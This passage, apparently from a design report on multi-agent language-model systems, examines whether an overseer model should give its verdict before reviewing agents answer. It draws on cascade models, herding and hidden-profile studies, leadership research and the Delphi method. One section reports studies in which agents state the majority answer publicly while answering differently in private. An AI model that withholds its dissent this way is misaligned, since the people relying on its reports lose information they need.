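Now the overseer speaks before the five agents. It is right 80% of the time, each agent is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. An agent whose evidence contradicts the overseer's verdict should still accept that verdict, because the 4:1 odds in its favor outweigh the 7:3 odds against it. All five agents therefore repeat the verdict, and the decision is right 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that, in their model, everyone follows the first person whenever that person has the most accurate evidence.

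If the overseer stays silent and the five agents answer at the same time, a majority is right 83.7% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (30.9%), exactly four (36.0%) and all five (16.8%).

The overseer can do better by combining their answers with a sealed view of its own. The best way to combine independent verdicts is to give each one a weight equal to its log odds:

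weight = ln[accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)]

The overseer's verdict has a weight of 1.39 and each agent's has a weight of 0.85. If the agents split three to two against the overseer, the net weight against it is 0.85 and its view stands. If they split four to one, the net weight is 2.54 and they overrule it. The overseer should therefore keep its view unless at least four of the five agents disagree.

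At least four agents are wrong 3.1% of the time, and at least four are right 52.8% of the time. The overseer's accuracy under this rule is:

0.80 × (1 − 0.031) + 0.20 × 0.528 = 0.881

So having the overseer stay silent until the agents have answered raises accuracy from 80% to 88.1%. The next table shows the same calculation for overseers of different ability, with the agents' accuracy fixed at 70%.

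| Overseer's accuracy alone | Overseer opens and all five agents copy it | Overseer weighs five independent answers with its own |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 83.7% |
| 70% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 92.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 95.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% |

Agents that reasoned as the model assumes would not copy an overseer that is right only 60% of the time, because their own evidence is better, but agents that defer to its position as overseer might. Once the overseer's accuracy exceeds about 98.6%, its verdict outweighs those of all five agents combined, so they can no longer change the decision.

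The gain depends on the agents making different mistakes. If they share every error, their five verdicts contain no more information than one, and an overseer that accounts for this should keep its own view and stay at 80% accuracy. An overseer that treats them as independent will always adopt their unanimous verdict, and its accuracy drops to 70%. If the agents instead all succeed or fail together on some changes and err independently on the rest, the four-out-of-five rule is worse than ignoring them once they succeed or fail together on more than about 45% of changes. Agents that check different parts of the code should share fewer errors than five copies of one model with the same instructions.

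The calculation leaves out the possible benefits of an early view, which could point an agent to a risk it would have missed. It also assumes that the overseer weighs the verdicts correctly, which a language model acting as judge may not do.

### Putting the best-informed agent last

In the 1992 model, later people are better off if the first person is slightly less accurate than they are, rather than slightly more. If the overseer speaks first and is right 71% of the time, every agent copies it, so the fifth agent is also right 71% of the time. If the overseer is right only 69% of the time, the next agent follows its own evidence instead, and its verdict gives later agents new information. The fifth agent is then right about 80% of the time.

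This example requires agents that know everyone's accuracy to within a percentage point, which real agents don't. But the reason for the difference applies more widely. A trusted first speaker can stop the others from revealing what they know, while someone with better evidence who speaks late can break a wrong cascade, because that person has less reason to copy. Bikhchandani and colleagues concluded that it may be best for people to decide in order from least to most accurate, though they found it hard to see how such an order would arise by itself. Courts impose something like it when they make junior members vote first, and a developer can program agents to speak in that order.

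An early hint can do harm even when it is true on average. In the same paper, publishing weak evidence before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the first person's choice becomes less informative and this loss outweighs what the evidence adds. After a cascade has begun, publishing new evidence can only help, since people's choices have already stopped carrying information. A little evidence can break a cascade, because everyone in it relies on the evidence of the first few people. An overseer with a vague suspicion therefore has a stronger reason to wait than one with proof.

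### The first speaker's weight in a discussion

Agents in a discussion usually move part of the way towards what they hear rather than copying it outright, and they speak more than once. In *Anchoring in Deliberations*, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018) modelled such a group trying to agree on a number. One member announces an estimate and gives reasons, and everyone else updates. Then the next member announces their updated estimate, and so on for several rounds. Members who regard one another as equally reliable move halfway towards each announcement.

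Hartmann and Rafiee Rad proved that such a group reaches a consensus, and that the earlier a member speaks, the more their initial opinion counts in it. When listeners move halfway toward each speaker's opinion, each member's initial opinion has half the weight of the previous speaker's. In a group of six equals, the first speaker's opinion makes up 51% of the consensus, the second speaker's 25%, and the last speaker's less than 2%.

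Only the first speaker announces an opinion that the other members haven't influenced. The second member has already moved halfway towards the first speaker's opinion before speaking, so the second announcement partly repeats the first. The others then move towards the first speaker's opinion again.

The effect persists when members differ in reliability. In simulations, a first speaker with a reliability of 0.6 still had disproportionate influence in a group where everyone else had 0.9. A highly reliable member had much less influence when speaking in the middle or at the end than at the beginning.

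Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, compared the effects of speaking first and of social influence in simulated groups of 3 to 99 members who ranked three options. Each member's influence was set by a weight that determined how far the others moved towards that member's announcements. On average, speaking first brought the group's final ranking closer to a member's original ranking by 21.7% of the maximum distance, while having the highest weight brought it closer by only 2.4%.

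Weight mattered more than speaking first in the smallest groups. With three members, the highest-weighted member was at least as close to the final ranking as anyone else in 63.6% of runs, compared with 54% for the first speaker. With seven members, the first speaker was ahead. An overseer that opens a discussion is likely to have both advantages, which reinforced each other in these simulations. When the first speaker also had the highest weight, the benefit of speaking first rose from 21% to 41% of the maximum distance, and in groups of 23 or more the final ranking was always identical to that speaker's own.

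Both papers describe the effect as possible among rational agents, but their agents are rational only in a limited sense, because they treat each announcement as new although it partly repeats earlier ones. An agent that kept track of who had heard what could correct for this. The effect also shrinks when agents give less weight to others. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues stopped members from trusting anyone more than themselves, the advantage of speaking first fell from 21.7% to 4.7% of the maximum distance.

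Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also considered letting everyone announce their rankings simultaneously, but thought it unrealistic to expect people to hold back until they had heard from the whole group. With agents this is easy, because the program can withhold the other answers. In 2018 the two researchers could find no established empirical evidence for the effect they had modelled, but experiments with language models have since provided some.

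### When the stronger model opens

The best evidence comes from sequential debates that Xu and colleagues ran in 2026 between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. They formed ten pairings from seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, and gave every pairing the same 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks covering graduate-level science, other academic subjects and algebra.

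When the stronger model spoke first instead of last, it won 79.8% of disagreements, up from 58.8%, and the group's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.8%. The stronger model's accuracy alone was 62.3%, so the weaker models helped in both orders.

Most of the extra influence did not improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues could measure influence on about 45% of the questions, so a 21-point rise in influence means speaking first moved the result to the stronger model's answer on roughly 9 questions in 100. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 in 100, so many of those changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one.

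Speaking first increased a model's influence most when the models were close in ability. This added influence shrank by about 0.4 points for each percentage point between their accuracies. The gain in accuracy showed no sign of changing with the gap. An overseer only slightly better than its agents would thus gain the most influence from speaking first.

Speaking last did less damage when the stronger model resisted persuasion. Xu and colleagues told some models to be more agreeable or less agreeable, and this changed the results.

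| Stronger model's position and instructions | Disagreements it won | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First, no instruction | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Last, no instruction | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Last, less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Last, less agreeable, with more agreeable weaker models | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Last, more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |

When the stronger model was made less agreeable, it recovered about 70% of the accuracy it had lost by speaking last. Also making the weaker models more agreeable gave the stronger model more influence but lowered accuracy, presumably because the weaker models gave up some correct answers. When the stronger model was instructed to be more agreeable, the group did slightly worse than the stronger model did alone without that instruction. An overseer that listens first therefore has to be able to keep its view when the agents' arguments are poor.

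These results favour having the stronger model speak first rather than last in the same kind of debate. They are weaker evidence about an overseer with the power to decide. The stronger model had one vote in three, so it had to persuade at least one weaker model to win, whereas an overseer that decides alone doesn't need to persuade its agents.

The debates also had no round in which all three models answered separately before reading one another. Only the first speaker answered independently. Xu and colleagues did collect separate answers from every model, but only as a baseline for measuring accuracy and influence. A plain majority vote on separate answers would have done badly here, because the two weaker models were copies of each other and would usually have outvoted the stronger one with the same mistake. A judge that knew which model was stronger could have favored its answer instead.

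The stronger model had no title either, and the others didn't know it was stronger. Calling it the overseer might increase its influence in both positions. The experiment can't show whether a title would widen or narrow the gap between them.

### First to speak and last on the page

In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang and colleagues found that viewpoints placed later had more influence. This appears to contradict the previous finding, but they changed only the order in which an agent read the viewpoints, which the agents had already produced independently.

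A model may give extra weight to the last viewpoint in its prompt even when the first speaker has influenced all the later ones. In a sequential debate, the first speaker's influence appears to be the stronger effect, at least for the models Xu and colleagues used. If the agents answer independently, only the effect of prompt order remains, and a developer can randomise that order for each model that reads the answers.

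The effect of speaking first can also wear off. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent debated political questions. They gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and gave closing statements, while another model rated their attitudes from 1 to 7. The researchers tried all six speaking orders and found that order had a significant effect on average attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents leaned further right at the start if the Republican opened, and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes were usually similar whoever had spoken first.

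In Xu's debates, speaking order still mattered after four rounds. Longer debates may give agents time to recover, but the agents in the political debates also had assigned loyalties to return to. A reviewing agent has no assigned loyalty to "safe" or "not safe". If it abandons its first impression, only its own evidence can give it a reason to return, and it may have stopped looking for more.

### Herding in large groups of agents

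Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested how much early choices can influence a large group. They adapted the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. In their version, agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read the lyrics of those four and decided which to recommend. The study used 168,480 agents across 13 models.

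For each model, 1,440 agents chose without information about the others. Another 16 groups of 720 agents chose one at a time and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Half of those groups saw the titles in random order, and half saw the most recommended songs at the top. In every group, the counts started at zero.

In all 13 models, visible counts pulled the recommendations away from what agents of the same model chose independently. Parallel groups with the same model and songs also ended up with different favourites. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when titles were in random order, and for all 13 when popular songs were at the top.

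More capable models herded less. Models that don't reason before answering moved 2.4 times as far from independent choices as reasoning models when titles were in random order, and 3.2 times as far when popular songs came first. GPT-5 moved about as far as the people in the original experiment. But less herding did not mean that a group recovered from a bad start. In 15 of the 16 original human groups that could see download counts, later choices matched independent taste better than earlier ones, while the model groups showed no consistent improvement. The comparison with people is loose, because the people listened to songs by real bands while the agents read lyrics.

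The songs had no right answer, so the experiment can't show how much herding reduces accuracy. No single agent had a special position like an overseer's, either. But the counts influenced which songs the agents examined as well as how they judged them, and an opening view could spread in the same way. Herding decreased when Hashemi and colleagues let agents examine 12 songs instead of four. A reviewing agent with time to open only a few files faces a similar limit, and an early verdict could determine which files it opens. Assigning each agent its own part of the code would remove some of that choice.

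*The PIMMUR Principles* raises an objection to much of the research on herding in models.

The 2026 paper examines 576 simulations with language-model agents and finds that current models could guess what the researchers were testing in 65% of cases. It also reruns an earlier herding experiment in which an agent simply read how many others had chosen each answer. In the rerun, the agent joined a round-table discussion and had to infer the others' opinions from what they wrote. Herding fell considerably and disappeared in some set-ups. The odds that an agent changed its answer differed by a factor of about 1.5 between the two versions.

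The objection is strongest against claims that models herd for the same reasons as people. A developer, however, is concerned with how agents respond to the text they receive. The result suggests that a bare count or verdict influences agents more than the same opinion spread through a discussion. An overseer that opens with "this looks safe to merge" gives a bare verdict, and a program that tells each agent how many others have already answered "safe" gives a bare count, so the weaker effect in the discussion version offers little reassurance about either.

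### Early votes among people

A match between early votes and the final result is weak evidence of a cascade. *Governance in Social Media* (2010) examined elections in which Wikipedia editors vote publicly, one after another, on whether to promote a colleague. The first few votes strongly predicted the result, but with a few exceptions, the order of a given set of early votes made little difference. The most likely explanation is that strong candidates attract favourable votes throughout. Similarly, when agents end up agreeing with an overseer's opening view, the overseer may have persuaded them or may simply have been right.

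Sequential voting can help when a group has too many options to examine. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016) compared sequential with independent voting on explanations in online courses. In an art course, sequential voters concentrated their votes more on a few explanations, and there was a similar trend in a computer science course. The researchers suggested that this herding helped people find good explanations more efficiently. The benefit comes from directing attention to promising options, which matters less when five agents answer one yes-or-no question.

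The closest human test of who should open a discussion is *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020), which covered 1,544 papers and 2,797 reviewers at a large machine-learning conference. It tested whether the first argument in a discussion sways the reviewers who speak after it, and found no evidence that the opening reviewer's opinion affected a paper's outcome.

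These reviewers had all formed an opinion of the paper before the discussion began, whereas most of the agents in Xu's debates had read someone else's answer before giving their own. This may have kept the reviewers from following the first speaker, but the trial had no comparison group of reviewers without prior opinions. The reviewers were also peers, so the result may not extend to a discussion that the final decision-maker opens.

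## How a leader's early opinion changes what the group discusses

In a cascade, agents copy one another's verdicts. When agents discuss a change, they also exchange facts, and an early opinion from the overseer can influence which facts they mention and how carefully they read the others. Most of the evidence comes from people working on hidden profiles, which are tasks where the facts everyone has favour a wrong option.

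### The code review as a hidden profile

Until now, the agent that traces the callers could settle the question alone. Suppose instead that this agent knows an old phone app sends tokens in a format the new code rejects, but can't tell whether anyone still uses the app. Other agents have the missing information.

| Fact | Who knows it | What it suggests by itself |
|---|---|---|
| All the tests pass | All five agents | Safe |
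| The website and the current phone app log in correctly | All five agents | Safe |
| The new code closes a known security hole | All five agents | Safe |
| An old phone app sends tokens that the new code rejects | Callers agent | A problem only if people use the app |
| 30,000 customers logged in with the old app last week | Database agent | Nothing unusual |
| No test uses a token in the old format | Tests agent | A small gap in the tests |
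| The old app can no longer receive updates | Security agent | Nothing about this change |

Each of the five agents has three reasons to merge the change and at most one minor doubt, so all of them could honestly answer "safe". But their combined facts show that the change would lock out 30,000 customers and that no update to the customers' app could fix it.

In a hidden profile, each agent's evidence favors the wrong answer, so a vote before any discussion would be unanimous and mistaken. Five independent verdicts are more reliable than one when each agent's evidence usually favors the right answer, but they don't protect the overseer here. The overseer needs the facts themselves, either from the agents' reports or from their discussion.

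### The student election

In the classic experiment, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two members read the same pair. Some of these groups read descriptions that made B look best to everyone. In the rest, two members read descriptions that favoured B and two read descriptions that favoured C, because Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to make the discussion fuller. The members of every group together had all the facts about A, and the researchers warned everyone that the others might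 have read different things.

| | Everyone read everything | Private facts, all members steered to B | Private facts, members split between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% of 18 | 24% of 21 | 12% of 17 |

Discussion did not correct the members' incomplete views, and disagreement between supporters of B and C did not help either. Seven groups with private facts still chose A, and all seven included at least two members who preferred him from the start. After the discussions, members of the groups with private facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points.

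Stasser and Titus explained this with two biases. A group is more likely to mention a fact if more of its members know it, and members are more likely to mention facts that support what they already prefer. The first bias follows from arithmetic. If each of the five reviewing agents mentions any fact it knows half the time, a fact they all share comes up 97% of the time, but a fact only one of them knows comes up 50% of the time. The overseer needs to hear two private facts, that the new code rejects the old app's tokens and that customers still use the app, and it will hear both only 25% of the time.

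An early opinion works through the second bias, because it gives agents a preference before they have looked at anything. Suppose two agents each hold a contrary fact, and reading "this looks safe to merge" reduces each one's chance of mentioning it from 50% to 30%. Both facts would then come up only 9% of the time, down from 25%. These percentages are invented to show how a modest reluctance can make a group much less likely to reach an answer that depends on combining several agents' facts.

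### Hearing the facts but neglecting them

An early opinion can also do harm when the group discusses every fact. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) first tested people individually in a simulated group discussion. Jarrett (2010) describes the procedure in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*. Participants read partial information about several job candidates. Some then learned which candidates the other members supposedly preferred, and the rest did not. Finally, all participants received the other members' information.

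Everyone therefore had the facts needed to find the best candidate, but those who had learned the others' preferences did so less often. They had paid less attention to the new information, as a memory test also suggested. The researchers ruled out two other explanations, that participants were defending their own position and that they had too much to read. Learning the others' preferences made participants less accurate even when one of the other members favoured the best candidate. In a last experiment, 60 groups of three students discussed the candidates face to face, and groups that began by exchanging preferences again did worse.

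People can also read a fact and still weigh it unfairly. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, attribute some failures on hidden profiles to biased evaluation, which can occur even after a group has shared all its information.

If agents behave like these participants, a complete report from the callers agent may not be enough. The database agent could skim past the mention of the old app because the overseer has already called the change safe, and never connect the app with the 30,000 logins. But the preferences in these experiments came from fellow members. Members might defer more to a leader's opinion, or they might read more critically because they know the leader will make the decision and can be wrong.

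### Leaders who waited

*The Effects of Timing of Leaders' Opinions on Problem-Solving Groups* (Anderson and Balzer, 1991) reports the most direct human test of how the timing of a leader's opinion affects a group. In this field experiment, 19 university teams that ran student housing discussed two typical problems from their work. The researchers randomly assigned some leaders to state an opinion as soon as the team had heard the problem and others to wait until later in the discussion. Teams whose leaders waited came up with significantly more solutions, and those solutions were rated more feasible and more likely to be adopted.

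The experiment had only 19 teams, nine or ten in each condition, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The problems had no known right answer, and the experiment did not measure whether teams made more accurate decisions. The leaders who waited spoke while their teams could still change their minds, so the experiment compared disclosure before a discussion with disclosure during it. It did not test leaders who stayed silent to the end.

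More solutions can help even an overseer that has to answer "safe" or "not safe". For example, a reviewer might suggest merging the change while accepting the old tokens for another six months, which would close the security hole without locking anyone out. If the discussion begins with "this looks safe to merge", the agents have less reason to look for such a compromise.

The psychologist Irving Janis had given similar advice years earlier. He studied disastrous foreign-policy decisions and blamed many of them on groupthink, a desire for agreement that stops members from examining alternatives. He recommended that leaders stay impartial when they give a group a problem and keep their preferences to themselves at first. His cases make the advice plausible, but they cannot show how much a leader's early opinion mattered by itself, because the same leaders also chose their advisers and controlled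 the agenda.

### Leaders who took a side

Peterson (1997) later concluded that advice like Janis's exaggerates the harm of a leader's advocacy. *A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making* compared the effects of pushing for a solution with those of managing the discussion, in both elite and experimental groups. Managing the discussion strongly predicted how well a group worked and how good its results were, while pushing for a solution had fewer and less consistent links with outcomes.

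This doesn't contradict Anderson and Balzer, because Peterson measured whether leaders pushed for an outcome, which they can do at the beginning or the end. His results support giving agents good process direction, such as a standing checklist, more strongly than they support stating a view early. Advocacy could also have large effects that mostly cancel out on average, if leaders help when they are right and do harm when they are wrong.

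Cruz, Henningsen and Smith reported in 1999 that a directive leader who backs the best option helps the group. Von Wittich (2013), citing them in *Three Essays on Leader Individual Differences and Effectiveness*, points out a flaw in earlier hidden-profile studies, where leaders could improve a group's decision but not worsen it. He therefore designed an experiment in which a leader could do either. Groups of three students chose between two factory sites, and one student, picked at random, led the discussion and had the final say. Von Wittich distributed the facts so that either one or two members of each group began by favouring the better site. The table gives his statistical model's predictions for the 44 groups he analysed.

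| Who favoured the better site before the discussion | Groups predicted to choose it |
|---|---|
| The leader and one member | 97% |
| Both members, but not the leader | 77% |
| The leader alone | 65% |
| One member alone | 39% |

When two people were right at the start, the success rate was 20 percentage points higher if the leader was one of them. When only one person was right, the difference was 26 points. The leaders could have overruled their groups, but every group ended in agreement, so none needed to, and their influence came through the discussion.

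The percentages are rough. Random assignment left the groups unequal, so von Wittich had to adjust for the leaders' exam marks, personality and other traits, which is a lot of adjustment for a sample of 44 groups. He also had no leaderless groups for comparison, and he did not control when the leaders revealed their preference. Still, the results suggest that an overseer should consider its own accuracy before it joins the discussion.

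Leaders can also help by repeating private facts, which can keep those facts from dropping out of the discussion. *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz, 1998) found that groups discussed more facts, both shared and private, when their leader encouraged participation, but that directive leaders were more likely to repeat facts, especially private ones. Which style produced better decisions depended on what the leader already knew.

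*The Collective Preference for Shared Information* offers a reason why leaders are willing to raise such facts. Members seem more competent to each other when they mention something everyone knows, so private facts are less rewarding to share. Leaders, experts and people of high status already seem competent and need this approval less, so they discuss private facts more than others do. An overseer could use the same freedom to repeat the callers agent's finding about the old app without saying whether the change is safe.

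### Siding with the minority

The effect of a leader's opinion may depend on how many others share it. In *When leaders are in the numerical majority or minority*, Martin, Thomas and colleagues had students read about a seven-person team looking for a way to destroy a tumour with rays. Either five members or two, with or without the leader, supported cutting through the surrounding tissue to reach the tumour. The 102 students in the first experiment rated this solution from 1 to 9.

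When the majority supported the solution, adding the leader's support raised the average rating from 5.2 to 6.8. When only the minority supported it, adding the leader's support lowered the rating from 6.3 to 4.7. A leader's support therefore made people more likely to accept a popular solution and less likely to accept an unpopular one.

In a second experiment, 56 students also rated a better solution that the team had not discussed, aiming weak rays at the tumour from several directions. Students who had read that the leader sided with the minority liked it more. Martin and colleagues think readers usually follow both leaders and majorities without much thought, and that a conflict between the two makes them consider the problem itself.

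An overseer that speaks first can't count on this benefit, because no majority exists yet for it to contradict. If the agents defer to it, its view becomes the majority view, the combination that discouraged thought. The overseer could instead check the agents' separate answers first and speak only if most of them disagreed with it. But the students read a scenario alone, without discussion, so the experiments don't show that a real group would search more widely.

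The effect of a leader's style also depends on how familiar the problem is. In *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?*, Post, De Smet and colleagues (2022) put 72 teams through simulated emergencies. Teams made more accurate decisions in unfamiliar emergencies when leaders invited contributions, and more accurate and faster decisions in familiar ones when leaders were directive. Teams that know the standard response mainly need coordination, while those without one have to combine what their members know. By analogy, an early view from the overseer should do less harm in a routine update than in a rewrite of the login system, although directive leadership in this study involved much more than stating an opinion.

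### When authority beats debate

Debate takes time, and some of it benefits the speakers more than the group. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein, 2007) models a committee in which two members each have an idea. With probability α, an idea is good and brings everyone a benefit v; otherwise it brings nothing. The member whose idea is chosen also gets a private benefit b. A member with a mediocre idea will therefore prefer it to a rival idea of unknown quality whenever b is greater than αv.

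Members lose nothing by praising their own ideas, so the committee may need to investigate those ideas. A discussion of intensity d reveals the ideas' value with probability d and lowers each member's payoff by kd²/2, where k is higher for complex or urgent problems.

Under majority rule, both members promote their ideas whether or not they are good. Their praise carries little information, so the committee needs more discussion and still often makes a worse decision. If one of the two is a leader with the final say, the leader's idea becomes the default. The other member then speaks up only with a clearly better idea, and the leader has little reason to exaggerate. In this model, an early opinion from the leader is useful because it discourages weak objections.

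The same bias can make the leader too dismissive. Suppose a leader has a mediocre idea and will keep it unless discussion proves that the rival idea is good, which has probability q. Switching would gain the leader v − b, so the best choice of discussion intensity for the leader is

d = q(v − b) ÷ k

A member with no idea of their own would gain the full v and choose qv ÷ k as the amount of discussion. If b is 40% of v, the leader wants 60% as much discussion as that member does.

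Dessein found that majority rule can beat a leader when private interests are strong and the problem is complex. An independent moderator who ensures enough discussion before the leader decides can often do even better. If such a moderator is available and ideas are equally likely to be good or mediocre, majority rule is never the best choice. A developer can have the program or another model moderate the discussion while the overseer makes the decision. For simple problems with moderate conflicts of interest, however, the leader should also control the discussion, because the leader's willingness to investigate deters the other member from proposing a mediocre idea.

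Dessein's model only partly fits a code review. Reviewing agents usually gain nothing when their own answer wins, unless a developer scores them on how many of their findings the overseer accepts. More importantly, the members in Dessein's model know how good their own ideas are, and hearing the leader does not change what they know. In a hidden profile, the database agent doesn't realise that its login count matters, so an early verdict that discourages weak objections could also keep it from reporting the count.

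### Groups of language models

Language models also have trouble with hidden profiles. The language-model studies described here used groups of equals without an overseer, so they show how easily private facts get lost but not how the timing of an overseer's view affects this.

The largest test is HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026). In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. The shared facts make the hill look worst, because a mudslide blocks its walking trails. But each agent also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to the west, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the east, and the fourth that a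 fire now blocks the truck. Together, these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so only the hill is safe.

Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people with all the facts reached 60.4%. GPT-4.1 reached 73.3% with all the facts, but groups of GPT-4.1 agents reached only 23.3%.

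To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or to use them, Li and colleagues made every agent reveal everything it knew in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so these models could use the facts once they had them. Only telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information brought accuracy to 46.7% on the three tasks tested.

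By contrast, people in Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's experiments neglected facts they had received. But they had learned the others' preferences first, whereas the agents revealed their facts before the discussion. Nobody has shown that the agents would use the facts equally well after reading an overseer's verdict.

Longer discussions and larger groups did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds but 13.3% after 20. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tasks differed between group sizes. Adding one agent with instructions to disagree doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2% but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. An overseer therefore can't assume that opening with a contrary opinion will bring out private facts.

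In Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, every Claude model except Mythos 5 did worse than chance, with success rates of 17% to 36% on tasks that offered only two options. The shared facts had led their groups to the wrong answer, and discussion rarely changed that.

Anthropic also tested the opposite weakness by having an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Trusting a lone report more would help a group solve a hidden profile but make this agent easier to fool. The overseer faces the same problem when only one agent reports the old phone app, since that agent could be mistaken. Checking the app's code would resolve this better than a general rule about whom to trust.

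Appointing a leader had little effect in another of Anthropic's experiments, in which groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups had a "CEO" agent that assigned the work, some had fixed roles, and some organised themselves, but all the games were bad. Building a game is very different from pooling facts for one decision, so this result is only weak evidence about how an overseer would affect a review.

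### Agents that hide their disagreement

An agent may also have the right answer and keep it to itself. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled what happens when the majority an agent sees contradicts its private answer. With probability c, the agent withholds its dissent and states the majority's answer instead. If it does, it then adopts that answer privately with probability a. Agents that voice their dissent may reconsider when they meet disagreement, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer.

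Suppose nearly everyone starts out wrong. The few agents with the right answer gain supporters at a rate of (1 − c)γ and lose them at a rate of ca. Their number grows only if c is below a critical value:

c* = γ ÷ (γ + a)

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical value is about 0.55. If agents withhold 40% of their dissent, the correct minority grows by 16% per round at first. If they withhold 70%, it shrinks by 17% per round and the group stays wrong.

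Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models in August and September 2026. In each round, every agent answered once to the group and once in private, after being told nobody would see the private answer. The difference between the two answers shows what the agent withheld, though the private answer is not necessarily what the model "really" believes. Instructions to value cohesion increased withholding, and instructions to answer honestly reduced it. The further withholding rose above a group's critical value, the less the group gained from discussion. This pattern also appeared on HiddenBench and a medical test but was unclear on a test of multi-step questions.

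When the researchers forced agents always to withhold dissent, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. Forcing them always to voice it helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini. The other three already said in public what they answered in private, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal.

Models that reason before answering withheld less but adopted the majority's answer more readily. Turning off their reasoning made discussion more useful. These models also tended to share evidence that supported their own answer and withhold evidence for the right one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, revealed more of the deciding facts but used them less well.

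If an overseer opens with "safe", agents might withhold more information and adopt its answer more often, but the study did not test this. If the agents also share evidence selectively, their reports would contain mostly facts in favour of merging.

Agents also withheld private facts less often when those facts were strong. The rate was lowest on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out an option and so gives its holder a clear reason to object, and highest on the medical test, where even the crucial clue looked weak beside the shared description of the case. In the code review, the callers agent has an obvious reason to mention an app whose tokens the new code rejects. The database agent's 30,000 logins look like ordinary traffic, so the group could easily miss that fact even if every agent is willing to disagree with the overseer.

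## Delphi, nominal groups and other procedures that delay disclosure

If an early verdict makes agents copy one another and hold back what they know, the obvious remedy is to collect everyone's answer before anyone sees a verdict. Researchers have designed procedures for doing this with human experts since the 1950s. The procedures differ mainly in what participants see after the first answers and how much the organiser may say.

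### Delphi, step by step

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described it as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback in between, meant to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. It has four steps:

1. Each expert answers alone, on paper or by computer.
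2. A facilitator summarises the answers and sends the summary to everyone without names.
3. The experts revise their answers in private, usually over two or three rounds.
4. When the answers stop changing, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the last round as the group's judgement.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. The facilitator invites anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half of the answers to defend or reconsider it.

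Suppose the five reviewing agents each estimate the chance that the code change is unsafe. The agent that traces the callers has found the old phone app and writes 90%. The other four write 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The facilitator reports a median of 20%, asks the agent at 90% for its reasons, and passes them to the other four without naming the agent. All five then estimate again.

Only the first round is independent, because every later estimate depends on the feedback. Dalkey (1969) writes in *The Delphi Method* that the procedure is meant to limit the influence of dominant individuals, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform. Anonymity keeps agents from deferring to the overseer in later rounds, because they don't know which estimate is the overseer's, though the median can still anchor them. The facilitator may explain the procedure, report the figures and relay arguments, but should not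 favour an answer.

The justification for taking the median, as Dalkey pointed out, is that it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual estimates. If the truth lies above the median, for example, every estimate at or below the median is at least as far off. But this guarantee is weak, because the median can still be badly wrong, as it is in the code review, where the median of 20% is closer to the truth than two agents' estimates.

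### Delphi against averages and meetings

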